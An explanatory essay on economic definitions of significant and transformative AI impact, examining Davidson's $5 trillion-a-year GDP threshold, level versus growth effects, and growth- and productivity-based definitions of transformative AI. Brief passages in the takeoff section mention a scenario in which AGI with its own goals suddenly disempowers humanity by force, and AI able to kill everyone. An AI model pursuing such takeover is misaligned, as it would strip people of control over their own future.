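# Defining "significant" and "transformative" AI impact in economic terms, and the threshold of $5 trillion a year

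## Background: GDP, AI takeoff and why a threshold is wanted

Forecasters often want to predict when artificial intelligence (AI) will begin to matter to the world at large, and when it will have changed the world as much as farming or the steam engine did. Words like "significant" and "transformative" are too vague to date either event, so some forecasters tie them to economic statistics. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), did this in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. He calls AI's economic impact significant once AI is "adding ~$5trillion/year to global GDP". GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of what an economy produces in a year. He calls the impact transformative once AI causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, for example by making economic growth about ten times faster.

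### What GDP measures

GDP is the market value of all final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2.50, and the baker sells the bread to a family for $4. The three sales total $7.50, but GDP rises by only $4, the value of the bread. Adding up each producer's value added (sales minus the cost of materials) gives the same answer: $1 for the farmer, if we ignore the seed, and $1.50 each for the miller and the baker. So does adding up incomes, because each of those dollars becomes someone's wage, rent or profit. Our World in Data, a statistics site, lists these as the expenditure, production and income approaches.

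GDP is a flow, measured per year, unlike wealth. A $5 trillion rise in the value of a company's shares does not itself add anything to GDP. GDP is also gross. The World Bank makes no deduction for equipment that wears out or natural resources that run down, according to the notes to its *Gross Domestic Product for World*. If the baker replaces a broken oven, the full price of the new one counts towards GDP, although the bakery is no better equipped than before.

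Nominal GDP values each year's output at that year's prices. Real GDP corrects for price changes, so it tracks quantities. If a baker sells the same number of loaves next year but raises the price from $4 to $4.40, nominal output rises by 10% and real output doesn't change. Better products count as more real output, so statisticians have to judge how much better this year's phone is than last year's.

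### The size and growth of the world economy

Gross world product (GWP) is GDP for the whole world. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, also describes it as the number of people in the world times their average income, so that it can double because there are twice as many people or because people are twice as rich. (Historically it has grown through both.)

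Adding up countries' GDP requires a common currency, and the choice of exchange rate makes a large difference to the total. The two options are the market rate, at which banks and traders swap currencies, and purchasing power parity (PPP), the rate at which a sum of money would buy the same goods in each country. A haircut in Delhi costs much less than one in New York, so it counts for a fraction as much at market rates but about the same at PPP. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes world output both ways, and the figures below come from its *Statistical Appendix* (2026), released in April.

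| | Market exchange rates | Purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|
| World output, 2025 | $118.2 trillion | $210.3 trillion |
| World output, 2026 (projection) | $126.3 trillion | $222.8 trillion |
| Real growth, 2026 (projection) | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Average real growth, 2008–17 | 2.4% | 3.3% |

The world economy is nearly 80% larger on the PPP basis than at market exchange rates. It also grows faster on that basis, because poorer countries carry more weight in the total and have been growing faster. The IMF projected 3.9% real growth in 2026 for emerging and developing economies and 1.8% for advanced ones. In the table, world output at market rates rises by 6.9% in dollars between 2025 and 2026, but only 2.6 points of that is real growth. The rest comes from higher prices and exchange-rate movements.

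PPP is better for comparing countries' output and living standards, as the World Bank advises users of its data, while market rates are better for working out what a sum of dollars would buy on world markets, where chips and oil cost roughly the same for everyone. PPP figures also involve more estimation. According to the FAQ for the IMF's *World Economic Outlook (WEO)*, the Fund starts from the 2017–21 results of the International Comparison Program, a worldwide comparison of prices, and extends them to other years.

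The World Bank put world GDP in 2025 at $118.35 trillion at official exchange rates, almost the same as the IMF's figure. For 2026, the IMF's October forecast implies slightly more than $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's chart of IMF data, *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the October forecast for real growth was 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025.

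These rates are ordinary by modern standards. Davidson notes that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, a pace at which it doubles every 20 to 30 years. Ten thousand years ago a doubling took about 3,000 years, though data that old are very uncertain. He uses "explosive growth" to mean 30% a year, ten times the modern rate, at which the economy would double every two to three years. As an illustration, he uses the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

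### Productivity and the labour share

An economy can produce more because people work more hours, because they have more machines and buildings to work with, or because the same hours and the same machines yield more than they used to. Total factor productivity (TFP) is a measure of that last source of growth: output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists usually calculate its growth as a remainder:

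TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × labour growth) − (capital share × capital growth)

Suppose an economy's output grows by 3%, hours worked by 1% and the capital stock by 3%, and workers and owners of capital each receive half of all income. Labour then accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the growth and capital for 1.5, which leaves 1 percentage point for TFP. Economists use this remainder as a proxy for technology because they have no more direct measure. But it also includes everything else the formula leaves out, such as better management, factories running closer to full capacity, and errors in the data.

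The labour share in the formula is the part of national income that goes to workers, with the rest going to owners of capital. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses a world GDP of about $100 trillion, about half of which pays for human labour. All human work therefore costs around $50 trillion a year, which gives a rough sense of how much AI could take over. The labour share can change, though. When a machine takes over paid work, some of the income may pass from the worker to the machine's owner, even while GDP is rising.

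### Takeoff in capabilities and takeoff in impact

AI researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from important to world-changing. Takeoff is fast if that period is short, such as a month, and slow if it is long, such as 50 years. Some authors define takeoff as starting later than Davidson does. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term for the step from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Davidson concentrates on an earlier stretch, from AI that is still below human level but already hugely consequential up to human-level AI, because he thinks it accounts for more of the disagreement about takeoff speed.

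He then splits the question in two. Capabilities takeoff concerns how quickly AI systems improve as they collectively approach and surpass human intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at the far end of this process. The *Takeoff speeds report* defines it as a system, or a collection of systems, that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can. These include the cognitive parts of manual jobs, such as when a plumber looks at a leak, listens to the pipes and decides what to do next. Only the physical part of the plumber's job falls outside the definition. Impact takeoff concerns how long AI takes to go from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one. A system that could do a tenth of the world's office work, but that nobody has put to use, would count towards capabilities but not impact.

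Davidson expects a fast capabilities takeoff to make a fast impact takeoff more likely, but he describes two cases in which they come apart.

In one scenario, AI improves very quickly, but regulation, safety concerns and other obstacles keep advanced systems out of the economy. If those obstacles ease only over many decades, impact takeoff is slow even though capabilities takeoff was fast.

In the opposite case, adoption delays get shorter as systems get better. Suppose a moderately useful system appears this year and takes ten years to spread, while a far better one appears eight years from now and takes only three. Their effects arrive in years 10 and 11, even though the inventions are eight years apart. This seems plausible, since a more capable system may require fewer changes to the work around it. Davidson also gives an extreme version, in which regulation prevents nearly all economic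 impact from AI until AGI with its own goals suddenly disempowers humanity by force. In that version, GDP would show almost nothing unusual until it was too late.

The gap between AI's capabilities and its impact can also differ between areas. AI might transform one field while regulators or a shortage of physical equipment hold it back in another, so Davidson allows for separate definitions of "significant" for unemployment, military power and technological progress.

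He thinks impact takeoff is probably the more important of the two questions, but also the harder to forecast, because more factors influence it. His model is most reliable on capabilities, and its impact figures leave out various possible delays. So a GDP milestone could well come later than the model predicts.

### Why anyone wants a start and an end point

Measuring the speed of AI takeoff requires choosing a start point and an end point. Two forecasters could agree about what AI will do in each of the next thirty years and still disagree about whether takeoff is fast, because one starts measuring when AI adds its first trillion dollars to the economy and the other when AI does half of all work. Davidson says he knows of no very principled way to choose either point. The *Takeoff speeds report* does give reasons why the speed matters, and sensible points would presumably make the measurement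 relevant to at least some of those reasons.

Takeoff speed most obviously affects how much warning people get, meaning the time between clear evidence that AI is dangerous, or that it will be transformative, and the point of no return. "Point of no return" is the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's term for the moment when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. A faster takeoff leaves less time to respond, and fewer people will be paying attention when a response is needed.

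A fast takeoff also shortens the time available for a certain kind of safety research. Before anyone builds AI that could threaten humanity's existence, developers may build similar systems that are too weak to do so. Davidson expects alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, to be especially valuable at that stage, because those systems will be closer in structure and behaviour to the dangerous ones than anything earlier.

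The speed of takeoff also affects who ends up with power. If takeoff is fast, the technology has less time to spread around the world, so fewer actors will have it, and one of them is more likely to gain a lead in technology and other respects large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage. If takeoff is slow, AI short of AGI has time to change the world first, for instance by shifting the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. Detailed plans made today might then no longer fit, which Davidson thinks could favour building general influence over making specific plans.

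Davidson argues that, for any given difficulty of building AGI, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner, because the systems that come before it do more to speed up AI research. A slow takeoff therefore gives people more years with powerful AI around them but fewer years before AGI arrives.

His remaining reason is that predictions let people test their views. Someone with a definite view of takeoff speed can predict what should happen in the run-up to AGI, then gain credibility if it happens or change their mind if it doesn't. This only works if the prediction can turn out wrong, which is hardly possible for "AI will soon be a big deal" but is possible, at least in principle, for a claim about dollars of output per year.

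Davidson uses GDP to quantify impact because it correlates with military power, technological progress and civilisation's total capacity to produce things. He also expects growth to stay steady or slow down without advanced AI or a few other possible breakthroughs, such as radical biotechnology. If growth did speed up and no other cause was in sight, he would credit AI with the vast majority of the acceleration. But he warns that economic measures lag behind capabilities, so AI systems may become dangerous long before there are signs of it in the economy. This lag is a bigger problem when GDP is used as a warning than when it is used to check a forecast.

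## What "$5 trillion a year added to global GDP" means

Davidson describes a significant economic impact as AI "adding ~$5trillion/year to global GDP", which could mean two very different things. GDP is already an amount per year, so he might mean that AI makes annual output $5 trillion higher than it would otherwise have been, which economists call a level effect. Or he might mean a growth effect, in which the amount AI adds to annual output rises by $5 trillion every year, from $5 trillion in the first year to $10 trillion in the second, and so on.

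### Higher output or faster growth

The two readings give the same result in the first year but diverge quickly after that. The table below assumes a world economy of $100 trillion that would grow by 3% a year without AI.

| | Without AI | With a level effect | With a growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $103.0 trillion | $108.0 trillion | $108.0 trillion |
| Year 5 | $115.9 trillion | $120.9 trillion | $140.9 trillion |
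| Year 10 | $134.4 trillion | $139.4 trillion | $184.4 trillion |

With a level effect, growth jumps in the year the $5 trillion is added and then returns to about 3%, so after ten years the world is less than 4% richer than it would have been. With a growth effect, growth is 8% in the first year and still about 5% in the tenth, which leaves the world 37% richer after ten years.

Davidson almost certainly means the level effect. In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, he suggests AI's value-add to GDP (the amount it contributes to a year's output) as "a concrete way to define a startpoint" when measuring takeoff in years, and gives $5 trillion a year as his example. Elsewhere he matches a value-add of $500 billion a year to AI automating about 1% of cognitive tasks. That only makes sense for a level effect, because AI that has automated 1% of these tasks will contribute roughly the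 same $500 billion next year unless it automates more.

The growth reading would also put Davidson's milestones in an odd order. The footnoted passage starts counting when world growth reaches 5% a year, which he picks as a sign that "crazy stuff is happening". Adding an extra $5 trillion every year would raise growth in a $100 trillion economy to about 8%. It would be strange to offer 8% growth as an alternative to a 5% starting point, and even stranger to call it only "significant".

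AI's contribution would rise gradually, and the threshold marks the year in which it passes $5 trillion. In a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast quoted in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), Briggs and Kodnani estimated that generative AI could eventually raise annual world GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over a ten-year period. If that gain built up evenly, AI's contribution would rise by $0.7 trillion a year and pass $5 trillion in the eighth year. On the growth reading, however, the same forecast would never come close to the threshold, because the contribution would rise by only $0.7 trillion each year.

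An economy on that path might not look unusual. A gain of 7% over ten years adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. On the IMF's figures, world growth at market exchange rates fell by nearly that much between 2018 and 2019, from 3.2% to 2.6%, years before generative AI could have had any noticeable effect.

### What AI adds and what it could add

The $5 trillion refers to output that AI *is* adding, whereas most of Davidson's forecasts concern output that AI *could readily* add. His headline result is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He equates the 20% starting point with AI that could readily increase world GDP by about $10 trillion a year, assuming organisations deployed it wherever profitable.

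AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the engineering and rearranging the work around it, and could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority. They don't actually have to make the changes. For AI to readily *automate* the task, Davidson also requires enough computing power to replace everyone doing it. His example in the *Takeoff speeds report* is email. If people worldwide write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion similarly useful ones a day.

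Suppose an AI system that can do most tax accounting appears in 2030, chip factories have made enough chips to run it for every client by 2031, and accounting firms don't start using it until 2036. AI could readily perform the work from 2030 and readily automate it from 2031, but the gain wouldn't appear in GDP until 2036.

Davidson expects gaps like this to matter a great deal. His model leaves most of them out, so he expects the time between AI *actually* adding $10 trillion a year and AI being able to kill everyone to be many years shorter than the model predicts. He thinks the dangerous systems could plausibly come first. A $5 trillion threshold should be reached somewhat sooner than a $10 trillion one, but the same delays apply to it.

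Investors may not wait for either. The model assumes that they "wake up" to AI's potential, and start spending much more on chips and research, once AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. That is about $3 trillion a year of potential output by the arithmetic below, though most of it might not yet be produced.

### The arithmetic from tasks to dollars

Davidson converts tasks into dollars by multiplying the share of work AI takes over by the yearly cost of all human work, which is about $50 trillion, or half of a $100 trillion world GDP. If AI took over 1% of that work, it would add about $0.5 trillion a year, and if it took over 20%, it would add about $10 trillion. He doesn't derive the $5 trillion threshold this way, but by the same calculation it is equivalent to 10% of cognitive tasks.

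The percentages convert so neatly because of how Davidson weights the tasks. He doesn't count them, since there is no obvious way to say whether "giving medical advice" is one task or a thousand. He weights each one by what people earned while doing it in 2020:

weight of a task = total pay earned while doing that task ÷ total pay earned while doing all tasks

Someone who earns $40 an hour and spends two hours a day proofreading adds $80 a day to the total for proofreading. "10% of cognitive tasks" therefore means tasks that account for 10% of pay, which might be many low-paid tasks or a few well-paid ones.

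Davidson calls the $10 trillion figure a bit high. Many tasks are partly physical and partly cognitive, so some of the pay he counts is for work that AI can't do without a robot body. If, hypothetically, a quarter of all pay were for physical effort, 10% of cognitive work would be worth $3.75 trillion a year. But he also gives a reason to think the estimate is too low, which is that AI will probably be cheaper to run than the people it replaces and so will probably produce more at the same tasks. For example, a company that could only afford to translate its contracts might start translating every email.

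The sum also depends on what happens to the people. If AI takes over $5 trillion worth of work and everyone who used to do it sits idle, the world produces about as much as before. Output rises by about $5 trillion only if those people move on to other work that is worth about as much. In Davidson's growth model they do, and immediately. (He lists the missing delay among the model's limitations. The model also allows for larger gains than this simple sum.)

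Spending on a task also tends to fall as a share of GDP once AI does the task cheaply. This is a case of the Baumol effect, in which the parts of the economy that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending. Davidson points out that total GDP still rises by the full amount, but adding up what customers pay for AI would not give the $5 trillion. When he was writing, estimates of the AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion. He took them as a sign that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, while noting that AI's effect on GDP might be larger than its market.

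The sum also leaves out the cost of running the AI. Davidson defends this in the *Takeoff speeds report* with a rough calculation. At the time, renting an advanced AI chip cost about $1 an hour, and the chip could do about 10^14 calculations a second. A standard median estimate for the human brain is 10^15, so ten chips, at $10 an hour, would match it. He expects computing to get cheaper still, so AI that can do a task at all should soon do it for less than a person would charge. This argument could fail if AI were adding trillions of dollars to the economy, because demand for chips might drive their price back up. It could also fail if the first system able to do some valuable task were very expensive to run, in which case Davidson thinks it makes more sense to track when automation becomes profitable than when it becomes possible.

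Finally, the 2020 weights will go out of date. New tasks appear over time, some because of AI, so tasks that accounted for 10% of all pay in 2020 might account for much less by the time AI can do them.

### Why not a smaller or larger figure

Davidson describes start and end points of this kind as "pretty arbitrary". AI's contribution to GDP presumably passes $5 trillion with nothing special happening there, just as it passes $4 trillion and $6 trillion. Davidson chose 20% of tasks as the start point for capabilities. He considers 5% too low, because a few one-off successes such as automating driving could account for it, and 50% too high, because AI might by then already be having a roughly transformative impact. Converted to dollars with his calculation, those limits are $2.5 trillion and $25 trillion a year.

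The $5 trillion threshold is near the bottom of that range, at twice the figure he rejects as too low and half the one he settles on. A couple of successes on the scale he imagines for driving would reach it. That would be a serious flaw in a measure of capabilities, since self-driving cars are little evidence of how close AI is to doing everyone else's job. It seems less serious in a measure of impact. If AI replaced most of the world's paid drivers and did one or two other things of that size, most people would call the economic effect significant, however narrow the systems were.

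The $5 trillion figure refers to actual output, while the $10 trillion figure refers to what AI could produce if organisations used it wherever it was profitable. AI could therefore meet the $10 trillion threshold while its measured contribution was still well short of $5 trillion.

### A fixed sum in a growing economy

Davidson doesn't specify which year's dollars he means. This already matters because the world economy has grown and prices have risen since he wrote, so $5 trillion is now a smaller share of output. The table shows how much smaller, using the World Bank's figure for 2025, the IMF's October forecast for 2026 as reported by Voronoi, and the IMF's April projections for the other two rows. The share of tasks is calculated on his assumption that half of world output pays for labour.

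| | World output | $5 trillion as a share of output | Equivalent share of cognitive tasks | 5% of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's round figure | $100 trillion | 5.0% | 10% | $5.0 trillion |
| 2025, market exchange rates | $118.4 trillion | 4.2% | 8.4% | $5.9 trillion |
| 2026, market exchange rates | $128 trillion | 3.9% | 7.8% | $6.4 trillion |
| 2031, market exchange rates | $158.4 trillion | 3.2% | 6.3% | $7.9 trillion |
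| 2026, purchasing power parity | $222.8 trillion | 2.2% | 4.5% | $11.1 trillion |

If nobody adjusts the $5 trillion threshold, real growth and rising prices will shrink it from a tenth of the world's cognitive work, which it represented in 2023, to about a sixteenth by 2031. On the IMF's April figures, world output at market exchange rates rises by 23% in dollars between 2022 and 2026, about half from real growth and the rest from prices and exchange-rate movements. The price effect could get larger. The IMF expects world inflation of 4.7% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027, according to the Associated Press's *IMF Raises its Forecast for World Growth this Year* (2026). If dollar prices rose by 4.7% a year for a decade, $5 trillion would buy what $3.2 trillion buys now.

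The choice of exchange rate makes a bigger difference than either. At purchasing power parity (PPP), $5 trillion corresponds to only 4.5% of cognitive tasks, which is below the 5% that Davidson thought too low to use. Davidson uses market rates, since he takes his $100 trillion from the World Bank's series in current US dollars. But a forecaster who took the dollar figure from him and the size of the economy from a PPP table would unknowingly use a much weaker threshold.

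Stating the threshold as "$5 trillion in 2022 dollars at market exchange rates" would account for inflation but not for economic growth. Stating it as a share of gross world product (GWP), such as 5%, would account for both. A share is also less sensitive to the choice of exchange rate, as long as the forecaster converts AI's contribution and total output in the same way. AI's measured share would still vary somewhat with where AI was used, because output in poorer countries counts for more at purchasing power parity (PPP) than at market exchange rates.

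*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a proposal from AI governance, takes the second route. It suggests that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. Its indicative threshold for a windfall is 1% of GWP, which in 2026 would be about $1.3 trillion a year for a single company. In its illustrative scheme, a company gives away nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%. At the time, Saudi Aramco was the only company with estimated profits above 0.1% of GWP. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06%.

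O'Keefe and colleagues considered a fixed sum but preferred a share of gross world product (GWP), because a profit that looks like a windfall today might look modest in a much larger economy, and a clause written for a world in which AI creates enormous wealth has to allow for unusually fast growth. The same reasoning applies to a threshold meant to mark the start of AI takeoff. Their worked example also happens to use $5 trillion, which Davidson treats as 5% of the world economy. A company that earned that much profit in 2060, in 2010 dollars, would be earning 1.8% of a projected GWP of $268 trillion and would owe $488 billion.

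The two thresholds measure different things, though, and there is no fixed rate for converting between them. The Windfall Clause uses one company's profits, while Davidson uses the amount AI adds to world output. If competition between AI companies kept prices low, AI could add 5% to world output without any of them getting near 1% of GWP in profit, because most of the gain would go to their customers. A company could also make huge profits by taking business from its rivals while adding little to total output. The profit threshold is easy to check, because checking it takes only a company's financial statements and an estimate of GWP from a body such as the World Bank. Checking Davidson's takes an estimate of what the world would have produced without AI.

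### Davidson's case for using GDP

A threshold in dollars of output is useful only if output tracks something people care about. Davidson doesn't explain why GDP should correlate with military power, technology and productive capacity, but the links are fairly intuitive. A country that produces more can spend more on weapons and laboratories, and better technology is one of the main reasons an economy can produce more. So if AI were adding a lot to GDP, it would probably be changing those things too. The correlation is presumably looser for an added $5 trillion than for GDP as a whole, since $5 trillion of cheaper customer service would help an army much less than $5 trillion of chips and drones.

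Davidson also uses GDP because it is grounded in something people already measure. Statistical offices publish it, though it has its own difficulties. Most measures of AI capabilities record how specific systems do on narrow tasks, such as their error rate on a benchmark. For takeoff, Davidson wants to measure what all AI systems can do collectively across all cognitive tasks, but he says in the *Takeoff speeds report* that he knows of no straightforward way to do this. His growth model does produce the share of tasks that AI could readily automate, but he admits that quantities like this risk being made-up concepts with no grounding in reality.

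Even so, he focuses mostly on capabilities. Forecasting GDP requires all the assumptions needed to forecast capabilities, plus assumptions about how much regulation and shortages of equipment or physical labour hold AI back, and how much tedious work it takes to fit AI into existing organisations. He also expects shortages of physical inputs to limit GDP somewhat. Building a house takes more than thinking, so going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might increase GDP by much less than a factor of two. He therefore reports both kinds of measure and goes by capabilities where the two diverge.

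The argument from measurability is weaker for the $5 trillion threshold than for GDP in general. Statisticians measure what the world produces, but they can't observe what it would have produced without AI, and the threshold depends on the difference. Davidson proposes crediting AI with any acceleration that has no other plausible cause, which could work well at 20% growth a year, and perhaps at 5%. But if AI took eight years to build up to a $5 trillion contribution in today's economy, it would raise annual growth by only about half a percentage point, and a change of that size would have many other plausible causes.

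## What counts as transformative

Davidson's upper milestone, transformative impact, should be easier to spot in economic data than an extra half a percentage point of growth. But forecasters and economists disagree about what to measure and how large the change must be to count as transformative. Some require only that AI could bring about the change, whether or not it happens.

### Comparison with earlier revolutions

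Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced "transformative AI" (TAI) as Open Philanthropy's term for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was deciding which causes deserved funding and wanted to know whether AI could match the most significant developments in history. He chose the two revolutions as benchmarks because he believes they changed civilisation fundamentally and permanently.

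This leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI also counts as transformative if it meets any of these conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people come to see as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over 50% of world wages.
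- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Only the condition about jobs and wages includes a number. It is close to Davidson's view that AI that does half of all cognitive tasks might already be roughly transformative, although Karnofsky also counts physical work.

Karnofsky chose not to require human-level intelligence. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it couldn't do most people's jobs. He notes that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. One reason is that the rough definition requires a transition to take place, whereas AI could meet the condition about wages by being capable of the work, even if nobody employed it.

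### Definitions based on growth

Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, defined TAI by a growth rate in a 2020 draft report on when it might arrive. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, she starts from the idea of an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. The blog post *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* quotes her numerical version: software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, assuming people use it everywhere that would be profitable. The economy would then more than double within four years of TAI's development.

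An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses a threshold of roughly 20–30%.

The assumption about profitable use makes Cotra's TAI a property of the technology rather than the economy. A system could qualify even if governments had banned it and GDP was growing at 3%. Davidson writes that strong reasons to expect 3% growth until 2100 would rule out TAI this century, but under Cotra's definition that only follows if people would use TAI once they had it.

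It also affects how to read Cotra's forecast, which gives TAI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. She bases this on estimates of the computation needed to train a sufficiently capable AI model, and Epoch AI's summary suggests that she would have used the same estimates under a somewhat different definition. Her forecast is therefore mainly about AI systems, and only indirectly about GDP. In AXRP's podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said that defining TAI by its impact helps to communicate what she cares about. When thinking about strategy, she has something more specific in mind, such as one deep learning model, or a cluster of similar ones, that automates enough tasks to speed up growth that much.

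Davidson's own threshold is explosive growth, defined as growth in gross world product (GWP) of more than 30% a year, whatever the cause. The 30% figure comes from history. In the data Davidson uses, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so 30% would be another tenfold increase.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a slightly different test: real GWP in some year must exceed 130% of its highest value in any previous year. In an economy that never shrinks, this is the same as 30% growth. It makes a difference after a disaster. If a war cut world output from $100 trillion to $70 trillion and it recovered to $95 trillion the next year, growth would be 36%, but nobody would be richer than before the war. Erdil and Besiroglu also specify output as statistical agencies would measure it under conditions at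 least as good as in today's frontier economies, including proper treatment of new products. (Whether real GDP would register a transformation even then is a separate question.)

### Definitions based on productivity and on levels

In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) define transformative AI as AI that produces a sustained rise in total factor productivity (TFP) growth to at least three to five times its historical average. They say this could happen because AI makes radically new goods, services or production processes possible, or because it changes which inputs are scarce (quoted on Wladawsky-Berger's technology blog, 2025).

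The threshold depends heavily on the historical period used. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) puts US TFP growth at about 0.6% a year before the mid-1990s, 1.5% during the decade of the internet boom and 0.4% since 2005. Three to five times the rate since 2005 is 1.2–2%, which the internet boom would have reached, while three to five times the boom's own rate is 4.5–7.5%. "Historical average" presumably means a longer period than either, but forecasters using this definition need to specify which.

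Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three levels instead of setting a single threshold. Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one area, such as warfare. Transformative AI could do so across most of society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI could cause a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. In another version of the paper, *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, they explain that people had been using one term both for changes the size of electricity and for much more drastic ones. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" therefore corresponds to their *radically* transformative level.

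| | Quantity | Threshold | Actual or potential use | Sustained or momentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, rough definition | Change in civilisation | Comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Actual | Permanent |
| Karnofsky, condition on wages | Tasks AI can do | Over 50% of 2016 world wages | Potential | Not applicable |
| Cotra | GWP growth | Ten times faster, about 20–30% a year | Potential | Long enough to double output in four years |
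| Davidson, explosive growth | GWP growth | Over 30% a year | Actual | Not specified |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, explosive growth | Real GWP | Over 130% of its previous maximum | Actual | One year is enough |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | TFP growth | At least 3–5 times the historical average | Actual | Sustained |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Breadth and depth of social change | Three levels, no numbers | Potential | Practically irreversible |

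### Three times normal productivity growth, or ten times normal GDP growth

The thresholds of three to five times normal and ten times normal apply to different quantities, so they are not looser and stricter versions of one test. In the example economy from the background section, output and capital grow by 3% a year, hours worked by 1% and TFP by 1%, and workers and owners of capital each receive half of all income. If TFP growth triples to 3%, output growth rises to 5% at first. Faster growth then pays for more machines and buildings, and once the capital stock is growing as fast as output, both grow at 7%. If TFP growth rises fivefold, output growth rises to 7% at first and eventually to 11%.

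None of these growth rates is close to the 30% a year that counts as explosive growth. With the same income shares, and capital keeping pace with output, 30% growth would take TFP growth of 14.5% a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would call AI's impact transformative if TFP grew at four times its normal rate for decades, but the economy would then grow at about 9% a year.

Explosive growth without measured TFP growth is also possible, at least in theory. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a simple model with no technological progress, in which people can build AI systems that do the work of human employees. If a system that does as much as an average US worker costs about $15,000 to build, the model economy can grow by over 30% a year as long as it saves at least a fifth of its output. All of that growth comes from adding more AI systems and other equipment, so statisticians who counted the AI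 systems as capital could record no TFP growth. In practice, AI this capable would probably also speed up research, and with it TFP growth, but the model shows that neither threshold implies the other.

### Four hard cases

The definitions treat some cases differently, such as the Industrial Revolution, a powerful AI technology that every government bans, a single year of 35% growth followed by a return to 3%, and a lasting rise in world growth from 3% to 10%. Several of the verdicts below are judgement calls.

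| | Industrial Revolution | Banned technology | One-year boom | Rise from 3% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Yes | Only by the detailed definition | Probably not | Probably, if it lasts |
| Cotra | No | Yes | No | No |
| Davidson | No | No | Yes | No |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | No | No | Yes | No |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Probably | No | No | Yes at three times, no at five |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, radical level | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably, if it lasts |

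The Industrial Revolution fails every test based on GWP growth, including Cotra's, which is supposed to make the comparison with the Industrial Revolution precise. World growth rose about tenfold, but only to 3%, and the rise took from 1400 to shortly after 1900. So growth of 20–30% can't be necessary for a comparable transition, though it might be enough for one. Measuring the total gain in output instead doesn't solve the problem. Eighty years at 3% multiply output more than tenfold, and no 80-year period before 1900 could have matched that, because growth was slower. By that measure, the growth since the Second World War has already surpassed the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky's comparison must therefore depend on something besides output, such as how deeply people's lives changed.

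The better definition for the banned technology depends on the question. Cotra's definition suits someone worried about theft or misuse, who has reason to care about a system that exists even if nobody may use it. Someone forecasting jobs and incomes needs to know what people do with the technology. The drawback of Cotra's definition is that nobody could use GDP figures to confirm that a banned system met it. At best, one country might allow the system and show what it could do.

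The one-year boom is a level effect that arrives very quickly. If AI made the world 30% richer within a year, growth would be explosive. If the same gain took ten years, it would add only about 2.7 percentage points to annual growth. Erdil and Besiroglu deliberately include the one-year boom. One of their three arguments for explosive growth is that rapid automation could cause a large, possibly temporary surge in output. Cotra's definition excludes the one-year boom because output would be only about 48% higher after four years.

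The rise from 3% to 10% seems the most troubling case for a 30% threshold. After 25 years of 10% growth, the world economy would be almost 11 times its starting size, compared with about twice at 3%. Most people would surely call that transformative. In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a number of economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. Even smaller accelerations would be remarkable. In a scenario from the research organisation RAND, AI agents add 3.8 percentage points to economic growth. That would raise 3% growth to roughly 7%, the same rate that a tripling of TFP growth produced in the example above.

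### Is 30% growth plausible?

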